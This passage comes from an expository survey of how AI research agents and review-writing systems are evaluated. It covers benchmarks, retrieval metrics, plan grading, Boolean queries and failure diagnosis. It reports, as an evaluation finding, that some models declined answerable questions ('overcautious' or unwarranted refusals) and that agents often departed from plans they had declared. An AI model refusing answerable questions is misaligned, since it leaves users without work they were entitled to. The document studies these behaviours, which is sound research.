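| arxiv.org search | 0.698 | 0.307 | 0.152 | 0.009 | 0.944 | 0.895 |
| Parallel search | 0.865 | 0.444 | 0.160 | 0.017 | 0.846 | 0.781 |
| Tavily search | 0.929 | 0.327 | 0.070 | 0.015 | 0.711 | 0.578 |
| Oracle, arxiv.org references | 0.782 | 0.487 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.955 | 0.899 |
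| Oracle, all references | 0.778 | 0.528 | 1.000 | 0.822 | 0.941 | 0.828 |

Nugget coverage is the share of essential facts from the human-written section that also appear in the generated one. Reference coverage is the share of the human authors' important references that the system retrieved. Document importance compares the citation counts of the system's references with those of the human authors' references. Citation precision is the share of citations that support something in their sentence. Claim coverage is the share of sentences whose cited sources support everything in them.

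With oracle references, retrieval and citation scores are near their maximum, but nugget coverage reaches only 0.528. Patel and colleagues conclude that the system struggles to bring out important facts even with good sources.

The high scores are less informative than they seem. Reference coverage is 1.000 by construction, because the tester supplied exactly the references used to calculate it, and document importance rises for the same reason. Citation precision was already 0.944 with arxiv.org search. The benchmark's overall score, a geometric mean of seven measures, rises from 0.286 to 0.808 with the arxiv.org oracle set. The changes in reference coverage and document importance alone would have raised it to about 0.73.

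The low nugget coverage deserves more attention, but some of the missing facts may not have been in the supplied papers. The essential facts come from the whole human-written section, while the oracle sets contain only the references that a language model labelled as important. Doctoral students who labelled a sample considered about half of the references important, and the model had picked out only about half of those, so the oracle sets may lack many papers that an expert would want.

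Even so, coverage depends heavily on which model writes the review. Given the same complete oracle set, the version of the system that runs on Llama-4 covered 35.0% of the essential facts, compared with 52.8% for GPT-4.1 and Claude. Replacing arxiv.org search with this set raised coverage by 10.9 points for Llama-4 and by about twice as much, 22.1 points, for GPT-4.1 and Claude.

### Whether review scores detect poor retrieval

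Switching the source of papers changed scores considerably in *DeepScholar-Bench* but much less in *LiRA* (Go, Ly and colleagues, 2025). LiRA is a system of several agents that outline, write, edit and check a review, all running on the small model GPT-4o-mini. The researchers first gave it the original references of 125 expert reviews in 23 subject areas, taken from Elsevier's ScienceDirect database. They then gave it the same number of references found by a search tool.

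| Measure | Original references | Retrieved references |
|---|---:|---:|
| Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 0.130 | 0.128 |
| Similarity of headings | 0.257 | 0.251 |
| Terms shared in headings | 0.056 | 0.054 |
| Terms shared in full text | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| Coverage (1–5) | 3.892 | 3.839 |
| Structure (1–5) | 3.264 | 3.411 |
| Relevance (1–5) | 4.296 | 4.270 |

Go and colleagues report that only two of the seven differences are statistically significant, and infer that LiRA performs similarly with retrieved papers. One is the drop in names and technical terms from the human review that also appear in the generated one. The paper is inconsistent about the other. The main results mark coverage as significantly lower, but the appendix gives p-values of 0.114 for coverage and 0.042 for relevance.

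The lack of significant differences is also weak evidence that the reviews were equally good. The researchers used a test for unrelated samples, although both sets of reviews covered the same topics. Comparing the two reviews of each topic would have been more likely to detect a small loss in quality.

The larger problem is that most of these measures cannot detect a poor source. The judge model scores structure from the outlines alone. For coverage and relevance, it compares sections of the generated review with the human one and judges whether they are broad and on topic. A review based on weak or marginal studies could score well on all three. Go and colleagues also measure citation quality, but they report no result for it with retrieved references. That measure would not detect poor sources either, since it checks only whether a cited abstract supports the claim.

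They also don't report how many of the original references the search tool found. If it found most of them, we would expect similar scores. If it found fewer than one in ten, as in the older experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, the similar scores would be a serious reason to doubt the measures.

*DeepScholar-Bench* suggests that the answer depends on the measure. Its organisation score, which is how often a judge prefers the generated section to the human one, was highest with Tavily search, which found the fewest important references, so this score clearly doesn't show how good the retrieval was. Nugget coverage is more informative, since it ranged from 0.307 to 0.528 with the same writers. But it reached 0.444 with Parallel search, which found only 16% of the important references, close to the 0.487 with the arxiv.org oracle set. Other papers evidently contain many of the same facts,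 so a low overlap with the expert's list doesn't always mean a poor review.

A more direct check would be to give the same writer versions of the list with a quarter, half, and all of the references replaced by distractors. A measure whose score barely changes as the list gets worse should not be used to show that retrieval is good enough.

### Supplied search results at TREC

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations organised with the US standards agency NIST, ran a similar test in 2024. In one task of its retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) track, participants wrote answers from a fixed list of 100 search results, and in another they did their own retrieval. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers scored the answers with nuggets, a method TREC introduced in 2003.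 Assessors list the facts that an answer should contain, mark some as vital and check which of them appear. DeepSynth-Eval's checklists work in much the same way. In a separate analysis, *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), people and language models checked the citations on 36 topics.

The 2025 edition used longer questions and kept both tasks, and several teams entered both. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) gives the share of vital facts that each entry fully covered on 22 questions. Judging by the names of the entries, a team from Tokyo using GPT-4.1 covered 48% with the supplied results and 47% and 49% with its own. The similar scores are unsurprising, because the team's retrieval was about as good as the organisers'.

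The cfdalab team's entries provide a better test. Every ranked list the team submitted to the separate retrieval task scored 0.53 or less on a measure of ranking quality, compared with 0.65 for the organisers' list. Its GPT entries still covered 37% to 38% of the vital facts with the team's own retrieval, about the same as the 38% they covered with the supplied results. With Llama, coverage fell from 33% with the supplied results to 27% with the team's own. If each pair of entries differs only in retrieval, the stronger model compensated for worse results and the weaker one didn't. A fact checklist can therefore detect poorer retrieval with one model and miss it with another, though 22 questions are too few to be sure.

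Like a review test, the TREC task fixes the sources and scores the facts, but its answers have at most 400 words and need little organisation. One advantage is that its facts don't depend on what one expert chose to put in one survey. TREC extracts them from relevant documents in the collection and, in 2025, had NIST's assessors edit them. The supplied list also comes from a search engine and still includes irrelevant results, which the writer has to reject.

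### Organising the papers without instructions

DeepSynth-Eval gives models instructions for arranging parts of the review, and TREC's answers are too short to need much arrangement. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested organisation without prescribing a scheme. It used 72 highly cited surveys on language models, each with a diagram that sorts its papers into categories and subcategories. Models received the titles and abstracts of the cited papers and had to build such a hierarchy.

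In 70 runs, the models' hierarchies averaged between 2.99 and 3.97 levels deep, compared with 4.86 for the experts'. GPT-5.6 Sol used twice as many categories as the experts (28.3 against 14.0), and almost half of them contained a single paper. When asked for more levels, the older GPT-5 reached the experts' depth, but two thirds of its categories then held only one paper, and its agreement with the experts' groupings fell by half.

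The researchers also tested their measures on deliberately bad hierarchies, which few studies of review writing do. The models scored between 28% and 30% on the measure of how well each paper's chain of categories matches the expert's, while a hierarchy with no organisation scored 27.5%. A hierarchy that kept the expert's category names but assigned the papers at random scored 77.3%. The score therefore depended mostly on the choice of names, and without these controls readers might have mistaken a one-point difference between two models for progress.

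Their measure of grouping, in which 0 means chance agreement and 100 a perfect match, has the opposite problem. On ten of the surveys, models scored 35.8 for agreement with the expert, while two people who sorted the same papers independently scored only 22.9 for agreement with each other. Above 22.9, a higher score may just mean a closer match to one expert's preferences. The depth of the hierarchies is better evidence, because both people built them about as deep as the experts did.

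### What the reference list gives away

A supplied reference list also gives the model an expert's judgement of what matters. Suppose the list for the street-tree review contains a dozen studies of air temperature and hospital deaths and only one satellite study of hot asphalt. The model can infer from the list that surface temperature is a side issue, without having to work out that most of the satellite papers are irrelevant. The list also shows where the topic ends and that the search is finished.

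Agents make these decisions badly on their own, at least compared with experts. When commercial agents in *TaxoBench* had to find papers from only a topic, the best one retrieved 20.9% of the papers the experts had cited, and newer agents reached 25.1% in a later test. Some of the gap reflects reasonable differences in selection, because an expert's list is only one of several good ones. But a high score on a supplied list is no evidence that a model could have assembled the list itself.

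The expert's choices also affect the marking. DeepSynth-Eval's checklist contains only what the survey includes, so a model gets no credit for reporting an important finding that the survey missed. The survey may also have been in the model's training data, and without a closed-book run for comparison, it is impossible to tell how many items came from there. *DeepScholar-Bench* reduces this risk by using recent papers.

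The lists in DeepSynth-Eval contain no distractors, unlike DeR2's full set of documents, so the agent doesn't need to leave any papers out. A tester could restore some of that filtering by mixing in papers that the experts had considered and rejected. Medical systematic reviews often list such papers, with the reasons for excluding them.

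## Judging plans and search queries on their own

A model given a finished reference list never has to decide what to look for. Testing that decision is awkward because a research agent's planning has at least three parts a tester could grade: the plan it writes before its first search, each query it sends, and the changes it makes to the plan after seeing results.

For the street-tree review, a specialist could grade the initial list of subgoals without running a search. The value of a query such as "canopy cover heat mortality" depends on which documents it returns, even if the wording looks sensible. A revision, such as adding a subgoal for air temperature, makes sense only if the first results were mostly satellite studies of hot asphalt. The initial plan is therefore the only part a tester can judge without retrieval. For revisions, the tester can at least keep retrieval constant by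 showing every model the same page of results and grading what each one does next.

### Grading a plan before anyone carries it out

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge that saw only the goal, the available tools and the initial plan. The judge scored each plan from 0 to 3 based on whether it covered the goal, chose suitable tools, put its steps in a sensible order and avoided unnecessary work. The paper then compared these scores with what happened when agents carried out the plans.

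None of the four benchmarks involves literature research. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores, Mind2Web and WebArena require an agent to operate websites, and SWE-bench Verified requires it to fix software bugs. The comparison of plan grades with success used only ALFWorld.

| How the agent used its plan | DeepSeek-V4: plan grade | DeepSeek-V4: success (%) | Qwen3.6: plan grade | Qwen3.6: success (%) |
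|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plan as text, actions chosen one at a time | 2.84 | 48 | 2.76 | 54 |
| Fixed plan, no changes allowed | 2.75 | 55 | 2.44 | 56 |
| One step at a time, with replanning | 2.84 | 64 | 2.66 | 68 |
| Subgoals handed to separate workers | 2.72 | 85 | 2.82 | 74 |
| Several alternative plans, best result kept | 2.53 | 91 | 1.94 | 79 |

The plans' grades barely predicted success. Within each row, the correlation between a plan's grade and success on that task was between −0.06 and 0.18, where 0 means no relationship. This may be partly because most plans received nearly full marks, so the grades varied little. How the agent carried out its plan also mattered a great deal. DeepSeek-V4's plans averaged 2.84 in two of the rows, but it succeeded 48% of the time in one and 64% in the other.

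Both models gave their lowest grades to the sets of alternative plans, which had the highest success rates. One set, for a task that involved heating a tomato, included one plan in case the tomato was in the fridge and another in case it was on the countertop. The judge was told to penalise redundant steps, which may explain the low grades, but checking two places is sensible when the tomato's location is unknown. A literature search starts with similar uncertainty, so a plan to search for "street trees", then "canopy cover", then "urban greening" could look repetitive to a judge and still be what the topic needs.

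Alternative plans also gave the agent more attempts, since it carried out about three plans per task and a judge picked the best result. To check how much this helped, Oota and colleagues gave an agent without a plan three attempts and the same kind of selection. That agent still scored 12 to 38 percentage points lower on ALFWorld, so the extra attempts explain only part of the difference.

Agents also often didn't follow the plans they had written. When agents had their plans as text and chose actions one at a time, they completed the planned steps in order in 12% to 45% of runs on ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, depending on the model. (The paper's abstract gives the range as 22% to 45%, omitting one model's 12.1% on SWE-bench.) On ALFWorld, agents followed longer plans less often, keeping to 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps and 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven.

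Agents that follow their plans more closely don't always succeed more often. When DeepSeek-V4 could replan after each step, it finished every step of its plan on all ALFWorld tasks but succeeded on about 63% of them. When it handed subgoals to separate workers, it finished the whole plan on only 37% of tasks but succeeded on 84%. The perfect completion rate is partly a result of replanning, because an agent that keeps rewriting its plan can hardly fail to follow it. It is also hard to say what counts as following a plan. Two people who judged the same 100 runs agreed on only 71 of them.

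I would use plan adherence to help diagnose problems in a research agent, but I wouldn't optimize for it. If the first search shows that a subgoal is irrelevant, the agent has a good reason to drop it, but a strict adherence check would count that as a failure.

### Plans for experiments, with and without search

An agent might write a better plan if it could look at the literature first. Two benchmarks compare plans written with and without search, but the plans are for experiments. For the street-tree question, an experimental plan would specify which streets to measure, at what height to put the thermometers, and what to compare the results with, while a search plan would specify which existing studies to look for and under which names. An experimental plan is also a finished product that another researcher could carry out. Search only supplies material for it, such as the names of suitable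 datasets, whereas the usefulness of a search plan depends on what its searches find.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, built a benchmark called SCOPE from 300 machine-learning papers. A model receives a paper's research task, related work and method, and must design experiments to test the method. GPT-5.2 compares the plan with the paper's own experiments and gives up to five points for each of six parts: the main experiments, the ablations (tests that remove one component at a time), further analyses, datasets, baselines and metrics. A part with a fatal flaw, such as an invented dataset, gets zero.

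Web search made no significant difference to the total score of five of the seven models. GPT-5.2 did significantly worse with search, falling from 18.22 to 16.77 out of 30. It gained 0.52 points in total on its choices of datasets, baselines and metrics, but lost 1.97 on its designs for the experiments themselves. Search also nearly doubled DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of fatal flaws, from 7.7% to 14.0%.

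The problem may be how the models used search. When GPT-5.2 chose its datasets and baselines in one stage and designed the experiments in another, with search still available, its score recovered to 18.51. A fuller workflow, with tools for reading papers and editing the plan, raised it to 20.47. This pattern fits Liu, Wu and colleagues' inference that unfiltered search results interfere with the model's own reasoning. The scores for datasets and baselines need some caution because the judge compares the model's choices with one published design, so a model that picks a different but equally suitable dataset may lose points.

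The marking in *Idea2Plan* (Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) leaves more room for alternatives. Each of 200 research ideas from a machine-learning conference has its own list of yes/no questions about what any reasonable plan should contain. Models wrote plans from a simple prompt, from fuller instructions, or as agents that could search for and read up to five papers. The software hid each idea's original paper and everything that cited it.

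GPT-5 satisfied 62.0% of the criteria with the simple prompt and 61.9% as an agent. GPT-4.1 rose from 34.9% to 47.4%, but search may not explain the whole gain, because the agent's prompt also had more detailed instructions. Fuller instructions without search helped the models too, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the agent doesn't beat these simpler set-ups. Every model improved, by 0.3% to 9.9%, when the researchers gave it up to three relevant papers they had picked by hand. The agents were evidently poor at finding such papers or at ignoring the irrelevant ones that came with them.

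### Changing the planner while search stays the same

One way to test search plans is to change how the agent plans, keep the search tool the same, and measure how much the final answers improve. *DeepPlanner* (Fan, Yao and colleagues, 2025), *DecomposeR* (Hussain, Wu and Lu, 2026) and *DAGent* (Liu, Sun and Tan, 2026) all report comparisons of this kind, but they differ in how much else changed along with the planning.

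| System | Change in planning | Gain (points) | What else changed |
|---|---|---:|---|
| DeepPlanner | Adds a written plan | 1.0 | Amount of training |
| DecomposeR | Trains the planner further; same model writes the answers | 4.4, 3.7, 8.1 | Probably the number of searches |
| DecomposeR | Lets the planner revise after the first results | 6.7, 5.3, 3.9 | Retraining, extra searches, probably pages read |
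| DAGent | Builds the plan gradually instead of patching a complete one | 5.3, 4.8, 4.0 | Fewer searches and tokens |
| DAGent | Builds the plan gradually instead of fixing it at the start | 14.0, 12.6, 10.0 | Probably more searches |

The gain for DeepPlanner is an average over seven question-answering tests. The other rows give one figure for each of three benchmarks.

DeepPlanner provides the weakest evidence. It requires a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write a plan before its first search, which the model can revise later. Trained with this requirement and ordinary reinforcement learning, the model averaged 64.4%, compared with 63.4% for DeepResearcher, an earlier system that doesn't require a written plan. Fan, Yao and colleagues trained their model on 3,072 questions with eight attempts at each, while DeepResearcher's developers used 8,000 questions with 16 attempts at each. The extra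 training should have favoured DeepResearcher, so the true effect of planning could be larger than one point, but other differences between the two separately trained systems may also have affected the scores.

The results for individual tests also don't fit the planning explanation well. The average score rose by about four points on the three tests where a question usually needs one fact, but fell by about 1.3 points on the four where the model has to combine several facts and a plan should help most. Most of that fall comes from one test, 2WikiMultihopQA, where the score dropped from 75.0% to 68.8%. The researchers also made the right comparison by removing the planning stage from their final system and retraining it under identical settings, but they illustrate the outcome with one question on which the version without a plan went wrong.

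That final system scored 67.1%. The extra 2.7 points came from two changes to training, while the planning stage stayed the same. One change strengthened the learning signal for words where the model's predictions were uncertain, which occur mostly in plans. The other gave more weight to efficient solutions of harder questions. So better training helps an agent that plans, but the result doesn't isolate the effect of the plan, because the training also changed how often the agent used its tools.

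DecomposeR makes the plan a separate object. The planner writes a graph with three kinds of node: search nodes hold queries, intermediate nodes hold instructions for combining evidence, and a final node produces the report. It runs the searches, revises the graph in light of the results, and passes it to an answerer. During training, the planner earns a reward for the revised graph before anyone has written an answer:

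plan reward = 0.4 × coverage + 0.3 × search quality + 0.3 × structure

An invalid graph scores zero. Coverage measures how closely the wording of the plan matches a checklist of points that a good answer should include. Half of the "search quality" score measures how closely the queries match the checklist, and the other half measures how different the queries are from one another. Neither half depends on the documents returned, so a well-worded query that found nothing useful would score as high as one that found the key paper, unless the planner noticed and replaced the query.

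Even so, rewarding the wording seems to improve the plans. When Hussain and colleagues removed the search-quality term and retrained the system, its average score fell from 51.7 to 49.1. In their best test of planning, GPT-4.1 wrote all the answers, using plans from different models. On DeepResearch Bench, it scored 35.4 with plans from a model that had only learned to imitate example plans, and 39.8 with plans from the same model after reinforcement learning. It scored 39.5 with GPT-5's plans, so the trained model, which has 8 billion parameters, planned about as well as GPT-5, at least when GPT-4.1 wrote the answers.

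The answerer is the same throughout, so better writing can't explain these gains. Some of them could come from more searching, because reinforcement learning made the planner's graphs larger, with more search nodes, and GPT-4.1 probably had more evidence as a result. A tester could check this by giving every planner the same number of queries.

The comparison with and without revision changes more things at once. It required a separate training run, and the revision step is also where the planner adds searches and chooses up to four pages to read in full. A planner that must keep its first graph therefore also reads less. The gain of 3.9 to 6.7 points reflects the whole revision step, including the extra searches and reading.

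DAGent's comparisons need no training. One model, Qwen3-32B, fills every role. An orchestrator divides the question into subtasks, and executors carry them out and report an answer, a confidence level and any remaining uncertainties. Liu, Sun and Tan tested three ways of planning on 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, using the same corpus and embedding retriever each time. The system scored 33.3% when the orchestrator wrote a complete plan and followed it unchanged, 42.0% when it wrote a complete plan and patched it as results came in, and 47.3% when it planned only the next few subtasks and extended the plan after reading the reports.

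The patched version used about 40% more tokens than the gradual one on these questions and made 35% more calls to search or open pages, so extra computing can't explain why gradual planning did better. The patched version had committed to more subtasks before it was clear which were useful. Gradual planning's advantage is only eight questions out of 150, from a single run of each version, but it also did better on the other two benchmarks.

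The version that stuck to its initial plan did much worse, with 21 fewer correct answers than the version that planned gradually. It couldn't add searches when a subtask failed, so it probably also gathered less evidence. Adding those searches is part of the purpose of revising a plan, and a judge who read only the initial plan would miss that benefit. DAGent provides less evidence about the queries, because the executors wrote their own in all three versions.

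### Boolean queries for systematic reviews

Medical researchers have graded individual queries for much longer than there have been research agents. A systematic review tries to find every study on a narrow question, and its authors usually search databases with Boolean queries, in which AND, OR and brackets specify exactly which records match. The published review lists the studies it finally included, which gives a tester an answer key:

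precision = included studies retrieved / all records retrieved

recall = included studies retrieved / all included studies

Suppose a review of street trees and heat deaths included ten studies. A model writes this query:

("street trees" OR "urban trees") AND mortality

It returns 200 records, including eight of the ten studies. Precision is 8/200, or 4%, and recall is 8/10, or 80%. Adding "canopy cover" to the first bracket and "deaths" as an alternative to "mortality" returns 500 records, including all ten studies. Precision falls to 2% and recall rises to 100%. The broader query gives the reviewers 300 more abstracts to read, but most would accept that to avoid missing two studies.

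A combined score can hide this preference. F1 is an average of precision and recall that falls sharply when either is low. It is 0.076 for the narrow query and 0.039 for the broad one, so the query that missed two studies appears almost twice as good. Even F3, which gives recall more weight, is higher for the narrow query (0.28 versus 0.17).

This affects how to read *Can ChatGPT Write a Good Boolean Query for Systematic Review Literature Search?* (2023), the first study of its kind to use ChatGPT. On one collection of reviews, ChatGPT's queries beat the original reviewers' queries on this type of combined score. But their high precision generally came with lower recall, which makes them poorly suited to systematic reviews, where recall matters more. Recall also varied more than precision when the researchers repeated the same prompt, so a single query is a poor sample of what the model can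 do. The researchers also compared two prompts that both included an example. The one that added a planning step, asking ChatGPT to first list the elements of the question, such as the patients and the treatment, produced narrower searches with higher precision and lower recall.

*Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (2025) tested more models and found the same general pattern. On one collection, the reviewers' own queries had 3.4% precision and 72.4% recall. With one of the prompts, OpenAI's o1 reached 5.2% precision and 57.9% recall, while the other models' recall ranged from 3% to 28%. One model's score is therefore weak evidence of how well language models in general write queries. The models tested are also now old.

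Even the reviewers' own queries missed more than a quarter of the included studies. Reviewers often find studies in other ways, such as following reference lists, and scoring only the query would not credit a person or an agent for studies found this way.

### Why a query has no score of its own

The precision and recall of a Boolean query also depend on the database that runs it. To see how much the search tool can matter, imagine a collection with three papers, searchable by title:

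- A: Tree canopy cover and heat-related mortality in European cities
- B: Urban greening and deaths during heatwaves
- C: Mortality of newly planted street trees

A model sends the query "Do street trees reduce deaths from heat?" Papers A and B are relevant, while C is about trees dying. A Boolean database that requires every word returns nothing, because no title contains "reduce". BM25 would probably rank C first, because it shares "street" and "trees" with the query. An embedding retriever should rank A and B first, because they are closer in meaning. The same query's recall over the top two results could therefore range from 0% to 100%, depending on the search tool.

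The reverse also happens. The query ("street trees" OR "canopy cover") AND mortality works as intended in a Boolean database, where it finds A and C and misses B. An embedding retriever doesn't apply AND as a filter and treats the operators and brackets as ordinary text. A model that has learned careful Boolean syntax may gain nothing from it there and could even do worse. Some developers now train retrievers on the reasoning that agents write before each search, and long, explanatory queries may work best with those retrievers.

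On BrowseComp-Plus, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Opus 4 when both used BM25 but lost when both used an embedding retriever, possibly in part because the two models write queries differently. To test query-writing fairly, evaluators would tell each model which search tool it is using, run all the queries on that tool, and then repeat the test with another. They would need to run the queries because a query's origin doesn't show how well it works. More than half of the agents' queries on BrowseComp-Plus started from the model's own hypotheses, which can lead to good or bad queries.

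A query's value also depends on what the agent has already found. A systematic reviewer may rely on one long query for each database, whereas an agent sends dozens of short ones, and a query that returns four relevant papers adds nothing if the agent has already read all four. DecomposeR's reward for dissimilar queries only roughly addresses this, because differently worded queries can return the same papers. Counting only the new relevant documents that each query returns is more accurate. By that measure, "canopy cover" might be the best query in the search if the agent sends it second, but add almost nothing if the agent sends it twentieth.

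## Finding which step failed in a complete run

A tester can let the agent finish a run and then search the log for the point where it lost the information it needed, without removing or replacing any part of the agent. The log shows what the agent had already found when it sent each query. It has to include every query and its results, the pages the agent opened, the text it saw from each page, and the final answer.

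For short questions with known evidence pages, finding the failed step can be almost mechanical. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) labels a wrong answer a retrieval failure if no evidence page appeared in any search result, a selection failure if evidence pages appeared but the agent never opened them, and a synthesis failure if the agent opened the evidence and still answered wrongly. In one run, the correct answer was the Taj-ul-Masajid mosque. Three of the four evidence pages were in the search results, but the agent opened none of them and answered "Faisal Mosque". In another run, the agent read a passage containing the answer, "Red", and replied "white".

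The mix of failures differs a lot between models. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) sorted 3,273 errors by agents that searched document collections with BM25. Reaching the wrong document accounted for 35.7% of the errors, and misreading the right page for 28.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at retrieval on 21.4% of all questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed at retrieval on 4.0% and at reading on 8.6%. Both used BM25, so the gap in retrieval probably reflects how the models searched. A tester with only one agent's log would still have to run its queries on another search tool to tell poor planning from a poor tool.

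Question difficulty can also make it harder to tell which step failed, since agents may both find less evidence and reason worse on hard questions. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) avoided this problem by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same BrowseComp-Plus questions. Six agents used the same scaffold and retriever, and whether they found the labelled evidence separated successful attempts from failed ones. Agents usually found useful evidence early or not at all, and later searches mostly returned redundant extracts.

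### Following one question through WebDetective

On the open web, you often can't tell from a log how an agent reached its answer, because the same fact appears on many pages. *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) introduced WebDetective, a benchmark that blocks most alternative routes to the answer. It has 200 questions and a copy of Wikipedia in which the agent can find each page on the intended route only by visiting the page before it.

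One question is who Kane Cornes's father is. In this copy of Wikipedia, an agent can find Kane's brother Chad on Kane's page, Chad's stepmother Nicole on Chad's page, and Nicole's husband, Graham Cornes, on Nicole's page. Graham is the answer, assuming the brothers have the same father. The question contains no clue to this route. A question in the style of BrowseComp would describe Graham as a radio presenter and former footballer at least 20 years older than his wife, so that an agent could check candidates against the description.

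The researchers built such questions by taking simple Wikipedia questions, blocking the direct link to the answer and looking for the shortest remaining route. They kept a question only if the model Qwen3-235B failed without the evidence, succeeded with all of it, and failed again when any one piece was missing. Human reviewers then accepted 200 of about 450 candidates.

An agent has *knowledge sufficiency* on a question if it has every fact in the chain, either from the pages it visited or from its own memory. Suppose it visits Kane's and Chad's pages but not Nicole's. The tester then separately asks the model to complete a sentence such as "Nicole Cornes's husband is ___". If the model answers correctly, its knowledge counts as sufficient. An agent that took a different route also qualifies if an LLM judge can answer the question from the pages it visited.

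With sufficient knowledge, answering "Graham" is a success in *knowledge utilisation*, a wrong name is a failure of synthesis, and declining to answer is overcautious. If the model couldn't complete the sentence, declining is a *good refusal*, and any name is an unsupported answer, even "Graham". Utilisation and refusal each get an F1 score, calculated from these quantities:

utilisation recall = correct answers with sufficient knowledge / questions with sufficient knowledge

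utilisation precision = correct answers with sufficient knowledge / questions attempted

refusal recall = refusals with insufficient knowledge / questions with insufficient knowledge

refusal precision = refusals with insufficient knowledge / all refusals

The benchmark then combines them:

generation score = (utilisation F1 + refusal F1) / 2 × share of questions with sufficient knowledge

### What happened to GPT-5's answers

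GPT-5 had a search score of 80.0% but answered only 50.5% of the questions correctly. The search score is its knowledge sufficiency, 79.0%, plus one point for correct answers that it reached efficiently by combining partial search with memory. GPT-5's published percentages correspond to these numbers of questions:

| GPT-5's knowledge | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
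| Sufficient | 88 | 69 | 1 | 158 |
| Insufficient | 13 | 27 | 2 | 42 |
| Total | 101 | 96 | 3 | 200 |

The difference between 80.0% and 50.5% understates the loss after the search. GPT-5 failed 70 of the 158 questions for which it had sufficient knowledge. Those failures make up 35% of the whole test, but the 13 questions it answered correctly without sufficient knowledge partly offset them in the overall score.

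*Demystifying Deep Search* contrasts GPT-5's generation score of about 23% with its sufficiency score of 79% and concludes that synthesis is the main bottleneck. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because the generation score is multiplied by sufficiency and so falls when search gets worse. Half of the remaining score comes from refusals, where GPT-5 scored 8.9%. The utilisation score also depends on search. An agent that attempted all 200 questions and correctly answered all 158 for which it had sufficient knowledge would have a utilisation score of only 88%, because the other 42 attempts would lower its precision. A simpler and better measure of how well GPT-5 used its evidence is the share of those 158 questions it answered correctly, which was 56% (88 questions).

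Grok-4 also answered 50.5% correctly, but its generation score was 34.7%. The main difference is that it declined to answer about a quarter of the questions. I calculate from the published scores that it had sufficient knowledge for roughly 30 of the 50 or so questions it declined, so many of these refusals were unwarranted.

The researchers also gave each model a clean version of the evidence it had found, without the failed searches and irrelevant pages. GPT-5 had failed 70 questions despite having sufficient knowledge, and it answered 52 of them correctly from the clean evidence. (The published rate of 32.9% matches 52 out of 158, although the formula in the paper divides by failures only.) The clutter is a plausible cause of those 52 failures, but some of the correct answers may be lucky second attempts. Across all the models, failing again with the clean evidence was more common than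 answering correctly.

My larger doubt about the sufficiency test is that asking a model to complete "Kane Cornes has brother ___" reveals that the brother matters, which the question was designed to hide. A model may be able to name Chad when prompted this way but never consider him during the search. WebDetective classifies this as sufficient knowledge with a failure of synthesis, but it could equally be a failure of planning.

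A diagnosis is more convincing if repairing the suspected step helps. The researchers built a workflow, EvidenceLoop, that stores the evidence an agent finds and checks each claim against it before accepting an answer. With DeepSeek-R1, accuracy rose from 20% to 25% while knowledge sufficiency stayed at 61.5%, as expected if the workflow improved synthesis. But the gain is only ten questions, and EvidenceLoop also ran several agents in parallel, which could also explain the improvement.

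### Facts that agents find and leave out

A research report has no single chain of facts to follow, so a tester needs a checklist of facts to look for at each stage. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built such checklists for *DRBench Pro* from links between Wikipedia pages. The benchmark has 144 research requests, with an average of 306 items each. For a request about the origins of roguelike video games, one item is that the genre takes its name from the 1980 game *Rogue*. Another is that players can get around a character's permanent death by restoring a saved file.

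For 24 of the requests, the researchers scored both the material that seven models retrieved from a fixed copy of Wikipedia and the models' final reports against the same items. The reports did not fully cover 47.0% of the items that the retrieved material had fully covered. In the table, breadth measures coverage across a request's main research directions, and the report lengths are averages over all 144 requests.

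| Model | Breadth: retrieved material (%) | Breadth: report (%) | Fully covered items kept (%) | Report length (words) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 49.4 | 44.4 | 65.6 | 2,302 |
| GLM 5.2 | 55.0 | 45.7 | 52.0 | 1,599 |
| MiniMax M3 | 53.5 | 42.8 | 56.7 | 1,995 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.4 | 44.4 | 56.5 | 1,477 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3 | 34.9 | 53.7 | 1,380 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 52.9 | 33.8 | 36.4 | 859 |
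| Gemma 4 31B | 43.7 | 30.0 | 50.7 | 630 |

Qwen3.7 Plus retrieved broader material than Qwen3.8 Max but wrote much narrower reports, so anyone who scored only the reports might have blamed its search. Its reports were short, but that doesn't seem to fully explain why they were narrow. When the researchers asked for 1,200 words, its reports grew from 878 to 1,163 words on average, while their overall coverage fell slightly, from 35.8% to 33.4%.

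The 47% also includes omissions that a good editor would make. A 2,000-word report can hardly cover 306 relationships, and someone writing about the origins of a genre may be right to leave out saved files. The models mostly dropped facts further from the topic. Qwen3.8 Max kept 88.1% of the items one link away from the main subject and 45.8% of those three links away. Marking some items as vital, as TREC does, would help separate poor selection from sensible editing.

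Grading errors can also inflate the loss. If the judge wrongly finds a fact in the retrieved material and the report doesn't contain it, the fact appears to have been lost in writing. Huang, Yan and colleagues found good agreement between their judge and people (an F1 score of 0.893 out of 1), but they checked this agreement on reports, not on the retrieved material.

### Scoring the findings before the report

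Another way to separate research from writing is to score the agent's findings as a list. *Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) divides a research task into finding the claims that answer a question and writing a report from them. Its benchmark, LiveDRBench, scores only the claims. Each of its 100 tasks has an answer key of claims, which may have subclaims that support them or add detail.

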